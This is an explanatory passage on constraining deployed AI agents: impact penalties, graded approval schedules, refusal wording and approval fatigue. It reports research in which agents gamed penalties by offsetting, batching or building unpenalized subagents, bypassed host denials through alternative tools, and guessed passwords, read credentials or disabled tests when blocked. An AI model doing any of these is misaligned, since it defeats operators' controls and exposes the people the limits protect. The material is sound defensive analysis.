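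Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves the sushi problem, but it can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work to avoid the penalty. In the Vase gridworld, a vase will fall off a belt and break unless the agent removes it, which earns 50 points. An intact vase counts as a deviation because the vase would have broken without the agent. Under several versions of the penalty, agents took the vase off the belt, collected the points, and put it back on the belt to break. If a support agent earned points for closing tickets and lost points for every account above yesterday's total, it might similarly create an account for a new customer, close the ticket, and delete the account.

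The stepwise baseline compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had taken the same earlier actions but done nothing in place of its last one. The agent receives a penalty for each change once, when it makes the change, and undoing it later doesn't remove the penalty. The agent could still cause delayed damage, for example by putting a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later. To catch this, the calculation runs both versions of the world forward with the agent inactive and compares what happens.

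| Penalty | Box | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, stepwise baseline | Traps the box | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability, starting state | Safe | Takes the sushi | Safe |
| Relative reachability (discounted), inaction throughout | Safe | Safe | Puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Safe | Safe | Safe |

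With a stepwise baseline, the unreachability penalty also encourages batching. It adds 1 for each irreversible action, so an agent that breaks 100 vases one at a time gets a total penalty of 100, while an agent that breaks them all at once by tipping over the shelf gets a penalty of 1.

These experiments are proofs of concept. The software computed reachability between all pairs of states, which isn't practical in anything much larger than a gridworld. The researchers also tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that produced the best behaviour, as judged by a score hidden from the agent. This required them to know already what good behaviour looked like, and an operator who knew that for every task would have less need of an impact penalty.

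*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes how hard β is to set without that knowledge. A common method is to start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. But the range of values that are both useful and safe can be narrow. If it runs from 3 to 5, a designer who starts at 10 and lowers β in steps of 4 will try 10, 6 and 2, going straight from an idle agent to a dangerous one.

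Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either, because a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Undoing an action is also sometimes right. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out so the wind doesn't knock over a vase inside, but the stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive to do so.

The size of an impact may also be a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty doesn't account for toxicity, just as a limit on truck drivers' hours doesn't account for their speed. The agent may therefore choose a reaction that produces a little waste, mostly toxic, over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing β doesn't solve this, because the plant shuts down if β is high enough and otherwise may still release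 the toxic waste.

### Handing the work to another agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In Armstrong's gridworld, a robot earns a reward if any robot presses a blue button. Its penalty depends on how much its own ability to reach a red button has changed. The robot assembles a second robot from nearby parts and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then act without restriction. This doesn't affect how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so building the second one incurs no penalty. From then on, the first robot stands still. A stepwise baseline compares each action with standing still, so the first robot never incurs a penalty for standing still, and the second robot can act without any penalty.

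Running the world forward doesn't necessarily close this gap. The builder can program the second robot to protect the first one's abilities as long as the first behaves as the simulation assumes, and to act without this restriction otherwise. A baseline of inaction throughout works better. In some of Armstrong's examples, the second robot then has to avoid pressing the red button, although it can still gain the power to press it.

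The underlying problem is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Even without a second robot, it can disable its own ability to turn and then walk straight past the red button without ever becoming more able to press it.

Defenders of attainable utility reply that the penalty should measure the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal, not a list of other goals. A second robot that kept this ability low would also keep the agent from achieving the goal, so the agent would have less reason to build it. This blocks the simplest version of the trick. But the agent could still arrange the construction so that pausing for a turn leaves it no worse off than continuing. No step of the work would then be penalized, and once the second robot was running, the agent could again stand still without penalty.

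Many agents in use today can start helper agents with a single call, without having to build them. The practical way to enforce a budget is to count a helper's actions against the budget of the agent that started it, as Agent libOS does. That works for helpers on the same host, but not if the agent can hire an outside service that the host doesn't monitor.

### Investors who avoid frequent losses

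Finance offers a more exact account of what happens when going far past a limit counts the same as going just past it. Many banks use value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small probability, such as 1%. A limit on value at risk restricts how often large losses happen, but not how large they are.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational, risk-averse investor does under such a limit. The investor's final wealth W must stay at or above a floor F with a probability of at least 1 − α:

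P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

In their model, the investor can arrange how much wealth to have in each possible future state of the market. Wealth in a bad state is expensive to arrange in advance, because everyone wants money when markets have fallen. Call this price, per unit of probability, ξ. It is low in good states and high in bad ones. The best plan divides the future into three regions:

- In good states, the investor follows much the same plan as without a limit, but ends up with a little less.
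- In intermediate states, the investor ends up with exactly F.
- In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor has no protection and ends up with less than without a limit.

The limit allows the investor to fall below the floor with probability α, and the investor saves the most money by giving up protection where it costs most. The money to protect the intermediate states also comes from the other two regions, including the worst one.

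Basak and Shapiro propose limiting expected loss instead. Their limit caps the present value of any shortfall in wealth below the floor, so a deeper shortfall uses up more of the allowance. The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, in which an investor with logarithmic utility starts with wealth of 1 and the floor after a year is 0.9. One limit allows a 1% chance of falling below the floor, and the other caps the expected shortfall at 0.01.

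| State of the market | No limit | Limit on the probability of a loss | Limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (ξ = 0.8) | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Intermediate (ξ = 1.5) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Among the worst 1% (ξ = 2.5) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Under the probability limit, final wealth drops suddenly from 0.90 to about 0.40 at the edge of the worst region. An investor who is near that edge partway through the year has a reason to gamble and puts more into stocks than an investor with no limit would.

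The probability limit does fairly little harm compared with having no limit. In the cases Basak and Shapiro calculated, it made losses in the worst states only 1% to 10% larger. But those losses were often two to ten times as large as under the expected-loss limit. So the better criticism of the probability limit is that it gives no protection in the cases people worry about most.

If many investors face the same kind of limit, it could affect the whole market. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002), found that such limits usually make a model market less volatile. But when conditions are very bad, investors in the model gamble, which can make extreme losses more likely, especially if the limit is loose.

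### Recomputing the limit as the agent goes

Basak and Shapiro's investor has to meet the limit only at the end of the year. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, objected that real firms recompute their limits as trading goes on. In their model, a trader under a continually updated limit always takes less risk than one with no limit, and extreme losses become less likely. The model's results are much the same whether the limit is on value at risk or on the average loss in the worst cases, because every limit of one kind has an equivalent limit of the other.

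*The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) describes how such a limit works. At each moment, the risk manager estimates the possible loss, assuming the trader's position will stay the same for a short period. As long as the asset isn't too attractive for its risk, limiting this estimated loss caps the size of the position at every moment. The trader can no longer plan to be safe in most scenarios and ruined in a few, because that plan would require exceeding the cap at some point.

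Less frequent checks probably help less. Basak and Shapiro report that many of their results still hold when the limit applies repeatedly. The thesis *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits* finds that adding an intermediate check improves both kinds of limit, but that the expected-loss version still controls risk better. The way a limit measures losses therefore seems to matter less when someone recomputes the limit more often.

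These investors all care about losing money. John Armstrong and colleagues (not the Armstrong of the subagent argument) instead study traders who share in the profits but can walk away from a disaster, and so care little about how large a loss is. Earlier work had found that one-off limits don't restrain such traders at all, even limits on the average loss in the worst cases, because the traders can construct bets that nearly always make a little money and very rarely lose an enormous amount. A continually updated limit does restrain them if it is strict enough. But Armstrong and colleagues argue that it can fail if the traders can buy derivatives, because they can then keep renewing bets of this kind while staying within the limit.

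A language model is more like these traders than like the careful investor, since it doesn't bear the losses it causes. This is a reason to have the host check the size of each action instead of relying on the agent to weigh a cost. It is also a reason to remove tools that can do a lot of damage through a small-looking request, such as the command that resets a volume.

### Three-strikes laws

California's three-strikes law of 1994 provides a test on people. It applied to anyone convicted of certain "triggering" offences, from burglary to murder. Their next felony of any kind carried double the normal sentence, and the one after that carried at least 25 years to life. For someone facing a third strike, a theft could therefore bring much the same sentence as a robbery.

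Radha Iyengar's *I'd Rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008) estimates the effects of California's three-strikes law using the fact that the order of a person's offences can change their strike count. Burglary is a triggering offence and theft isn't, so if someone has committed one of each, their next felony is a third strike if the burglary came first, but a second strike if the theft did. Iyengar compared people with the same record in a different order, before and after the law, using arrests in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego from 1990 to 1999.

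The law seems to have prevented a good deal of crime. The chance of reoffending within two years fell by 9 percentage points for people facing a second strike and by 14 points for people facing a third, from about 50% in each case. But among people facing a third strike who did reoffend, the chance that the new crime was violent rose by about 9 points. (The paper gives figures of 8, 9 and about 10 in different places.)

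The number of violent crimes can fall even when their share of all crimes rises. Suppose that, of 1,000 people facing a third strike, 500 reoffend before the law and 360 after it. If the share of reoffenders who commit violent crimes rises from 30% to 39%, the number of violent offenders falls from 150 to 140. If the share rises from 20% to 29%, the number increases from 100 to 104. Iyengar estimates that the law prevented 74,000 violent crimes a year in California by discouraging people from offending, while its flat penalty added 21,000 by making offences more serious. On those figures, the law reduced violent crime by 53,000 a year.

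Iyengar also considers whether anyone switched to more serious crimes, or whether the law mainly discouraged non-violent offenders, so that violent ones made up more of those who remained. About three-quarters of the fall in crime did come from non-violent offenders. But burglaries fell while robberies, which have a similar aim but involve force, rose as a share of new crimes. More of the rape charges also came with burglary or theft charges. Iyengar concludes that at least some people switched, which seems reasonable, but the data can't show how many.

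The results for second strikes make the switching explanation a little less certain. Doubling every sentence keeps sentences for more serious crimes proportionally longer, yet the violent share rose by about 4 points. Iyengar suggests that each extra year may matter less to someone who already faces many. The share could also have risen because some non-violent offenders stopped committing crimes.

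Among those who reoffended, the share doing so outside California rose by 6 percentage points for second strikes and 8.5 points for third strikes. Iyengar estimates that 50,000 crimes moved to other states. In a study of California alone, this rerouting would have looked like a success.

In *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, Marvell and Moody (2001) looked for a worse kind of substitution, in which a robber who faces life in prison anyway may kill a witness to avoid being caught. This could matter even if it is very rare. There are only about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes, so one extra killing per thousand would raise murders by about 17%.

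Marvell and Moody compared all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, including 24 that passed three-strikes laws between 1993 and 1995. The laws were associated with 10% to 12% more homicides in the short run, or about 1,400 a year, and 23% to 29% more in the long run. Other crimes hardly changed, so a general crime wave in those states doesn't explain the result. The association also remained when they allowed each state to have its own trend.

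The pattern across states is harder to explain. California sentenced by far the most people under its law, 142 per million residents by mid-1998, and had the smallest rise in homicides. Georgia, with the next most severe law, had the second smallest. Most other states hardly used their laws. Marvell and Moody suggest that severe laws also prevent some killings, and that criminals elsewhere may have feared a law that was unlikely to apply to them. Both are possible, but a law would normally have a larger effect where it is used more. Iyengar found that murder fell as a share of new crimes in California, and suggests that the death penalty still made murder more heavily punished than other violent crimes. The evidence that these laws caused killings is therefore fairly weak.

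Other studies differ on how much the laws deterred crime. According to Iyengar's review, Macallair and Males (1999) found negligible effects on crime in counties that enforced the California law strictly. Helland and Tabarrok (2007) found clear deterrence among people with two strikes. The effect was mostly among violent offenders, which fits poorly with the idea that the law mainly deterred non-violent ones. Iyengar argues that their comparison is unreliable because more defendants went to trial after the law passed, which may have changed who was convicted.

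### Graded controls for deployed agents

An operator usually can't add an impact penalty to a language model's objective, because another company has already trained the model. But the host can make larger actions slower, require more people to approve them, or insist that someone can undo them. For the refund agent, the schedule might look like this:

| Money leaving the company | What the host requires |
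|---|---|
| Up to 500 dollars | Nothing |
| 500 to 1,000 dollars | An hour's delay, during which staff can cancel |
| 1,000 to 5,000 dollars | Approval by one person |
| More than 5,000 dollars | Approval by two people, and payment in stages |

Under this schedule, a 700-dollar refund waits an hour, while cancelling the whole 2,400-dollar order needs a person's approval. If a single rule required approval for anything above 500 dollars, the two would be equally easy. The schedule has to cover the cancellation tool as well as the refund tool, or cancelling the whole order will still be the easiest action.

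A delay is useful mainly because it gives a person time to step in, and a longer delay for a larger action gives people more time when more is at stake. It doesn't deter a model in the way a longer prison sentence might deter a thief, because waiting is not a burden for the model. If the agent has a deadline, a delay may affect its choice, but it could also push the agent towards any route that has no delay. Waiting is a burden for the people who use the agent, so longer delays for larger actions probably influence them more directly.

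For deletions, it may work better to require that the action can be undone. Small deletions could go to a holding folder, and the host could block a volume reset until it has made a full copy somewhere the agent can't reach. The agent can still do the job, but a mistake is much less likely to be permanent.

How quickly the cost rises also matters. In the earlier batching example, an agent needed approval for 100 website changes a month, and the fixed cost of 9 per approval made 60 the best batch size. Suppose reviewers now add a cost of 1 for every change in a batch. The monthly total for this is 100 whatever the batch size, so the best batch is still 60. A cost that rises in proportion to size does nothing to discourage batching. If the extra cost is 0.01Q² for a batch of Q changes, it rises faster than the batch does, and the best size becomes

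Q = √(100 × 9 / (0.01 × 100 + 0.25)) ≈ 27

The operator wants website changes made in smaller batches, but the same kind of schedule for payments gives the agent a reason to split refunds, since two refunds of 350 dollars pass immediately and one of 700 waits an hour. Applying the schedule to each customer's running total prevents this.

A graded schedule can also make better use of reviewers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proper payments are above 500 dollars, and 40 of those are below 1,000 dollars. A single rule requiring approval above 500 dollars sends all 50 to a person. The schedule above sends only ten, so reviewers have time to read them. But the host has to know the size of an action before allowing it, which is easy for a refund and hard for a script that might delete anything. The host shouldn't rely on the agent's own estimate, and when it can't measure the size, it is safest to treat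 the action as large.

Similarly, Lindner and colleagues propose that a high impact penalty could prompt the agent to ask a person for feedback, as well as reduce its reward. This makes the exact value of β less critical. If the measure overstates the impact of a harmless action, someone spends a few minutes giving feedback, and the agent can still do the work once that person agrees.

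## Wording the refusal and offering a way to ask for more

An operator who sets a limit also has to decide what message the agent gets when the host refuses a call. One sentence in that message can determine whether the agent stops or looks for another way to get the same result. The agent also needs a way to ask for an exception, because any limit will block some requests that should be approved.

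### A hint next to a denial

Developers often write error messages that suggest what to try next, such as another tool, and this helps agents recover from faults. Lian and colleagues tested what happens when the same advice comes with a denial. They ran their nine models through the same 43 scenarios with and without a hint, for about 23,000 runs. The hint was one neutral sentence saying that if the first tool is unavailable, the second can do the job.

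The table shows the percentage of runs on the 35 everyday requests in which the agent went on to get the result with the second tool. Doing this after a denial counts as a bypass.

| Model | Denial | Denial with hint | Fault | Fault with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29 | 100 | 38 | 99 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30 | 88 | 67 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22 | 86 | 50 | 99 |
| GPT-5 nano | 15 | 77 | 65 | 97 |
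| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 75 | 53 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 72 | 17 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 46 | 21 | 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 18 | 17 | 55 | 62 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6 | 3 | 27 | 43 |

With the hint, seven of the nine models bypassed between 46% and 100% of denials, up from between 3% and 30% without it. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash mostly ignored the hint after a denial, but they also used it less after a fault. None of the nine models both resisted hints after denials and recovered well from faults, so choosing a different model probably won't solve the problem.

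The seriousness of the refused action again did little to stop agents from bypassing denials. Across all nine models, agents that saw the hint bypassed 62% of denials for high-risk actions, 60% for medium-risk actions and 48% for low-risk actions, though only three scenarios were low-risk. Eight further requests were improper in themselves, such as one from a user who wanted to delete the record of their own access. The six OpenAI models still bypassed between 40% and 80% of the denials of these requests.

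The hint doesn't have to be persuasive. In a test where it arrived in another tool's result, GPT-6 Luna bypassed 83% of denials when the result included the full sentence and 76% when it only mentioned a related tool.

GPT-4o mini put the customer file in the vendor folder in nine of ten runs with a hint and in none of ten without one. The hint suggested a tool for writing a new file, but in all nine runs the agent used a copying tool that appeared in neither the hint nor the host's rule. Blocking the suggested tool would therefore not have prevented any of the nine copies. The hint seems to have signaled to the agent that the goal was still achievable.

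All nine models are cheap, and three ran with reasoning switched off, so the most capable agents may behave differently. In every bypass, the agent found another route rather than substituting a larger action.

### Where the hints come from

Operators write some of these hints themselves. Lian and colleagues collected 403 distinct denial messages from public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. At least 62 suggested another way to continue. Most of these suggestions were harmless, such as editing a template instead of a secret file. But one policy blocks the command for deleting files and recommends the file manager instead, which can usually delete them too.

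Other hints come with third-party tools. Of the 99 most downloaded servers on npm (a large software registry) that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, at least 26 return failure messages with recovery hints. In three of them, a refusal or access error suggests another route. An operator who checks only the company's own policy files would miss these hints.

### Removing the hint and remembering the denial

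The host can distinguish a denial from a fault even when the agent can't. Lian and colleagues built several defences that use this distinction and tested them on four models, three that had followed hints and one that had not. In the table, recovery means the agent used the second tool after a fault, as it should.

| Defence | High-risk denials bypassed | Recovery from faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
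| Remove hints from all failure messages | 18% | 34% |
| Remove hints from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Rule in the agent's instructions | 39% | 71% |
| The same rule, with permission to recover from faults | 46% | 80% |
| Denial with labelled fields | 44% | 77% |
| Second model as a guard | 7% | 9% |
| Memory of denied effects | 0% | 81% |
| Memory, with hints removed from denials | 0% | 82% |

Removing hints only from denials lowered the bypass rate to what it was when agents never saw a hint, and reduced recovery almost not at all. The remaining 18% came from agents that found the second tool on their own.

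To deal with those agents, the host keeps a memory of each effect it refuses, such as a particular file ending up in a particular folder. For the rest of the session, it refuses any call that would produce that effect, whichever tool the agent uses.

The memory works only if the host can recognise the effect. In the experiment, the host used the same test the researchers used to score the runs, so it couldn't miss a bypass, and the design guaranteed the result of zero. A real host that identifies a customer file by its name could miss a renamed copy. The memory is an effect-level limit that switches on after a refusal, so it is as hard to build as any other effect-level limit.

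The memory refused a later call in 61% of denial runs when the hints stayed in place, but in only 15% when the host removed them. If a real host failed to recognise the effect in one in ten of these runs, about 6% of denied actions would go through with the memory alone, compared with 1.5% if the host also removed the hints. Removing the hints is therefore worthwhile even with a memory, and it is much easier than adding one.

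Whether the refund agent can get around a refusal depends a good deal on how broadly the host describes the effect. If the host records only "a refund of 700 dollars", the agent can still issue two refunds of 350 dollars or cancel the order for 2,400 dollars. The host can refuse both if it records "more than 500 dollars going back to this customer for this order".

### Why rules, labels and a guard did worse

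An agent's instructions can forbid it from reaching a denied result another way, but the model can still see the hint and decides whether to follow the rule. GPT-4o mini bypassed 85% of high-risk denials despite the rule. The rule also made models more cautious after faults. Adding explicit permission to recover from faults improved recovery, but bypasses rose again.

The labelled denial had separate fields for the decision, the denied effect and its scope (any tool, for the rest of the session). It also moved the hint to its own field, and the agent's instructions explained that suggestions there don't grant permission. These changes cut GPT-6 Luna's bypass rate on high-risk actions from 72% to 26%, but GPT-4o mini's stayed at 96%. The ordinary denial had already named the host's policy as its source, so the labels may have added little new information.

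The guard was a second model that reviewed every call after the failure. It blocked 90% of the calls it reviewed after denials and 88% of those after faults, so it prevented bypasses mainly by blocking nearly everything. However, the guard was GPT-4o mini, which in the main study was the worst of the nine models at distinguishing denials from faults. A better guard could do much better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, though it misses 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Even a good guard has to infer from the text whether a failure was a denial or a fault, which is information the host already has.

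The tests of rules and labels all left a hint in place, so they don't show how well a rule works without one. The choice of rule also matters. In experiments with read-only files, warnings against workarounds had uneven effects, and the only instruction that reliably prevented workarounds was to stop and report.

### Naming what is missing

Refusing without explanation may avoid the danger of giving advice after a denial, but it leaves the agent guessing, even when the agent could easily have met the rule.

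*LEANGUARD* compared two kinds of refusal, using five models on simulated customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. One stated only that the tool call had not gone through. The other named the rule the call had broken and explained how to satisfy it, for example by asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

With the fuller message, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action 48 times (9.1% of denied actions), up from 34 (5.5%). Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. It rose for four models and fell for the fifth, but most of the tasks the fifth model newly failed involved no denial, so the wording can't explain those failures.

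These hints point the agent towards meeting the rule, so they are safer than the ones Lian and colleagues tested, which pointed to a tool the rule didn't cover. LEANGUARD also checks every later call, so an agent that misuses a hint still can't make a forbidden call.

The study also sorted its 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them. The last column lists what a refusal could usefully include in each case.

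| What would fix the call | Denials | Useful content for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that belongs to the agent, not the customer | 534 | Which tools the agent may use |
| An earlier step, such as checking who the customer is | 298 | The missing step |
| Different values in the call | 252 | The value that failed and the rule |
| The customer's approval | 185 | How to ask for it |
| Nothing, because the action is already done | 191 | Confirmation that it is done |
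| Nothing, because the policy forbids it | 153 | A clear no, and whom to tell |

Fewer than one in ten denials were for actions that the policy forbids outright. If other customer service work is similar, most refusals can offer the agent a legitimate way to proceed.

When a value is wrong, the host could also propose a corrected call. LEANGUARD includes a search for such corrections. When the researchers later ran it on the recorded denials, it found an acceptable change for 88 of the 252 wrong values, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method. Operators should be wary of proposing corrections for a spending cap. If a refund exceeds a 500-dollar cap, the nearest permitted call is a refund of 500 dollars, and the agents in Stettler and colleagues' test already paid unrequested partial refunds.

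A refusal that names the rule also reveals the limit, so an agent that learns of a 500-dollar cap per refund may split a larger refund into smaller ones. Keeping a running total of refunds is a better remedy than a vague refusal, which would leave honest agents guessing what the rule is too.

### A tool for reporting a block

Agents cannot fix some blocks themselves. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks and then interfered with the environment, for example by making the source code read-only. In each run, they marked the step at which the agent's observations were enough to show that it was stuck.

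In runs where only outside help could remove the block, agents reached it after 7.5 steps on average and then made an average of 39 more calls. In 34.0% of runs, they continued to the 80-step limit. The researchers then repeated the runs, giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions for using it. The share of runs that hit the limit fell to 6.7%, and the average number of calls after the block fell to 17.5.

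The tool also made risky behaviour rarer. The researchers counted requests such as guessing an administrator's password, reading protected credentials or disabling the tests that the repair had to pass. All of these came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. They appeared in 3.89% of runs without the tool (about 166 of 4,271) and 0.68% of runs with it (about 29 of 4,271).

Guessing a password to edit one file is riskier than the edit, so some of these requests replaced a blocked action with a riskier one. The comparison is good evidence that giving agents an honest alternative makes such substitutions less common. However, the agents were blocked by broken or locked environments, and they may respond differently to a spending cap. The count also includes attempts that failed. Agents without the tool could already finish and report that they had not verified the repair, so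 the improvement came from something more specific than permission to be honest. The researchers added the tool and the instructions together, so the instructions may have contributed as much as the tool.

Models differed widely in how often they used the tool to request help. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 93.7% of runs with a lasting block, and Qwen3-Coder 30B in 19.7%. For Qwen, Chen and colleagues added software that detects signs of a block and reminds the agent to review what it can still do. On a separate set of tasks, this raised the share of blocked runs in which Qwen asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. For each accepted request, the researchers removed the block and let the agent continue from its saved work. Successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

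Giving agents an easy way to ask for help can also lead them to give up too soon. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. A host can reduce this by stating in the message whether a retry could work.

A model rated 3,149 of the requests and found that 74.1% contained enough information for somebody to act on. Almost all described what had blocked the agent and what help it needed, but 35.7% left out part of what the agent had already done or checked. In a refund request, that could be the most important information, because a reviewer who doesn't know that the agent has already paid 500 dollars may approve another 700.

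Some hosts also stop an agent after repeated denials. In Claude Code's auto mode, each denial comes with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, the host stops the model and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process. OpenAI's Codex also forbids workarounds after a denial. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user.

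In an illustrative example from OpenAI, an automatic reviewer denied seven of an agent's 10,000 actions. The agent found a safer alternative in four of these cases and asked the user in the other three. Lian and colleagues' results are a reason for some caution about inviting an agent to continue at all after a denial, although both companies' messages also tell it not to use workarounds.

### When the exception takes too long

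A medical trial shows how a strict refusal can cause harm when asking for an exception takes effort. Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is dangerous because it makes bleeding more likely. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a test of an alert that blocked orders for the antibiotic when a patient was already taking warfarin.

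The trial randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to either the alert or the existing practice, a warning call from a pharmacist. A clinician who wanted to override the alert usually had to phone the pharmacy. The only reason the screen accepted was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

The alert greatly changed clinicians' behaviour. After 57% of alerts, they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of equivalent orders in the control group. The ethics board had at first doubted whether it was right to deny the control group an alert that seemed so clearly useful, but it stopped the trial after about six months.

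Four of the 52 patients for whom the alert fired had gone without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The fourth was critically ill and didn't receive a preventive course of the antibiotic. A review of their records found no injury that the delays could have caused.

The trial didn't measure how much bleeding the alert prevented, so these delays don't prove that the alert did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar consider the balance of harm and benefit unclear. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, but it mentions this trial as an exception because of the delays.

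The alert's wording may have contributed to the four delays. It called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, and it mentioned phoning the pharmacy only for that drug. Clinicians ordering warfarin read that they should stop the antibiotic first. Two of the delays involved warfarin, though the trial can't show that a better message would have prevented them.

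A phone call can be a reasonable requirement when waiting does little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) cites a system that made doctors phone the laboratory before they could repeat certain tests. Doctors called after only 3% of the alerts, and the system saved about $184,000 in two years, not counting the doctors' time. But the low number of calls could mean that few doctors needed an exception, or that phoning was too much trouble. An operator who receives very few exception requests from an agent faces the same uncertainty, so they should read a sample of the refusals that led to no request.

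Horng and colleagues tried a gentler method. They put a red outline around any test already ordered for the patient, so that doctors saw the outline before ordering. Duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49%, but duplicate drug orders, which were already rare, did not clearly change. The equivalent for an agent is to state the cap in the refund tool's description, which may prevent some refusals.

### A refusal for the 700-dollar refund

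For the customer who is owed 700 dollars, the host could return this message:

> This request was denied under company policy, not because of a technical error, so trying again will not help. You requested 700 dollars, but without approval the company returns at most 500 dollars per order, whatever the payment method. To ask for the full amount, use the approval request tool. The refunds team answers within two working hours. Until then, tell the customer that the refund is awaiting approval, and continue with any other part of the task.

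The message names only one tool, which can't pay anybody, and doesn't mention smaller refunds, bank transfers or cancelling the order. Listing those routes as forbidden would name tools that the agent may not have considered, and for some models a bare mention was enough to cause a bypass. The host should instead block those routes itself by counting all the money that goes back for the order.

The approval request should contain the order, the amount, the reason, the evidence of damage and anything the agent has already paid or promised. The host should fill in the payments from the company's records, because agents often leave out what they have already done. The agent can supply the reason and attach the customer's photograph.

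Someone on the refunds team with authority over payments of this size should answer the request, with a named colleague as backup. Whoever gave the agent the task shouldn't answer it if they stand to gain from the refund. The approval should cover one payment of 700 dollars, for this order, to the original card. LEANGUARD similarly limits a customer's confirmation to one use for an exact action, and the confirmation becomes invalid if the relevant records change. If the host keeps a record of denied effects, the approval should lift the block for that one payment and leave it in place for everything else.

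The time allowed for an answer should depend on how much harm a delay would do. Two working hours is probably fine for a broken household item, but not for a customer stranded at an airport. The company also needs enough reviewers to answer within that time. If 50 of its 1,000 weekly refund requests are above the cap and each of those takes five minutes to review, the team needs a little over four hours a week. A much lower cap could produce so many requests that reviewers start approving them out of habit.

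If nobody answers within two hours, the host should pass the request to the backup. If the backup doesn't answer by the end of the day, the host should keep the request open, save the agent's work and tell the customer when to expect a decision. Ending the process, as Claude Code does when it has nobody to ask, is safe but can leave the customer without an answer.

The company could instead pay whenever nobody objects in time, as in the graded schedule, where a 700-dollar refund goes through after an hour unless staff cancel it. Suppose a late refund costs the company 35 dollars in goodwill and a mistaken one costs the full 700. If p is the share of unanswered requests that are mistaken, paying by default costs an average of 700p per request and holding the money costs 35(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 35/735, or about 4.8%, so paying is cheaper if fewer than one in 21 of these requests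 are mistaken. That share could rise quickly once a fraudster learns that unanswered requests are paid and sends claims when the team is asleep. For larger amounts, or payments that nobody can reverse, the host should hold the money until a person answers.

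## Keeping users from switching the limit off

The refunds team in the last example would get about ten approval requests a day, few enough to read properly. A developer working with a coding agent may get dozens or even hundreds, and can usually turn them off. People may switch off a limit that interrupts them too often, which can leave the agent with much wider permission than any single request needed.

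### How one request becomes a standing permission

When a coding agent asks to run a short Python script that renames some files, a busy user may approve it without reading it, or click "always allow" for every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run any program it writes in that language. A user who is tired of granting access folder by folder may give the agent an administrator's login. Users can also start the agent with no checks. In Codex, OpenAI calls this "Full access", and it turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox, which restricts the files and networks the agent can reach.

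People who see a lot of prompts tend to stop paying attention to them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

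If users switch off a limit, the company is worse off than if it had never had one only if it was relying on that limit. For example, it may have stopped making backups because a person was supposed to approve every deletion. Users can also adapt to a usage cap without switching it off, as Copilot users did when they combined several jobs into one request.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) gave a figure of 97%. These high rates don't necessarily show that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

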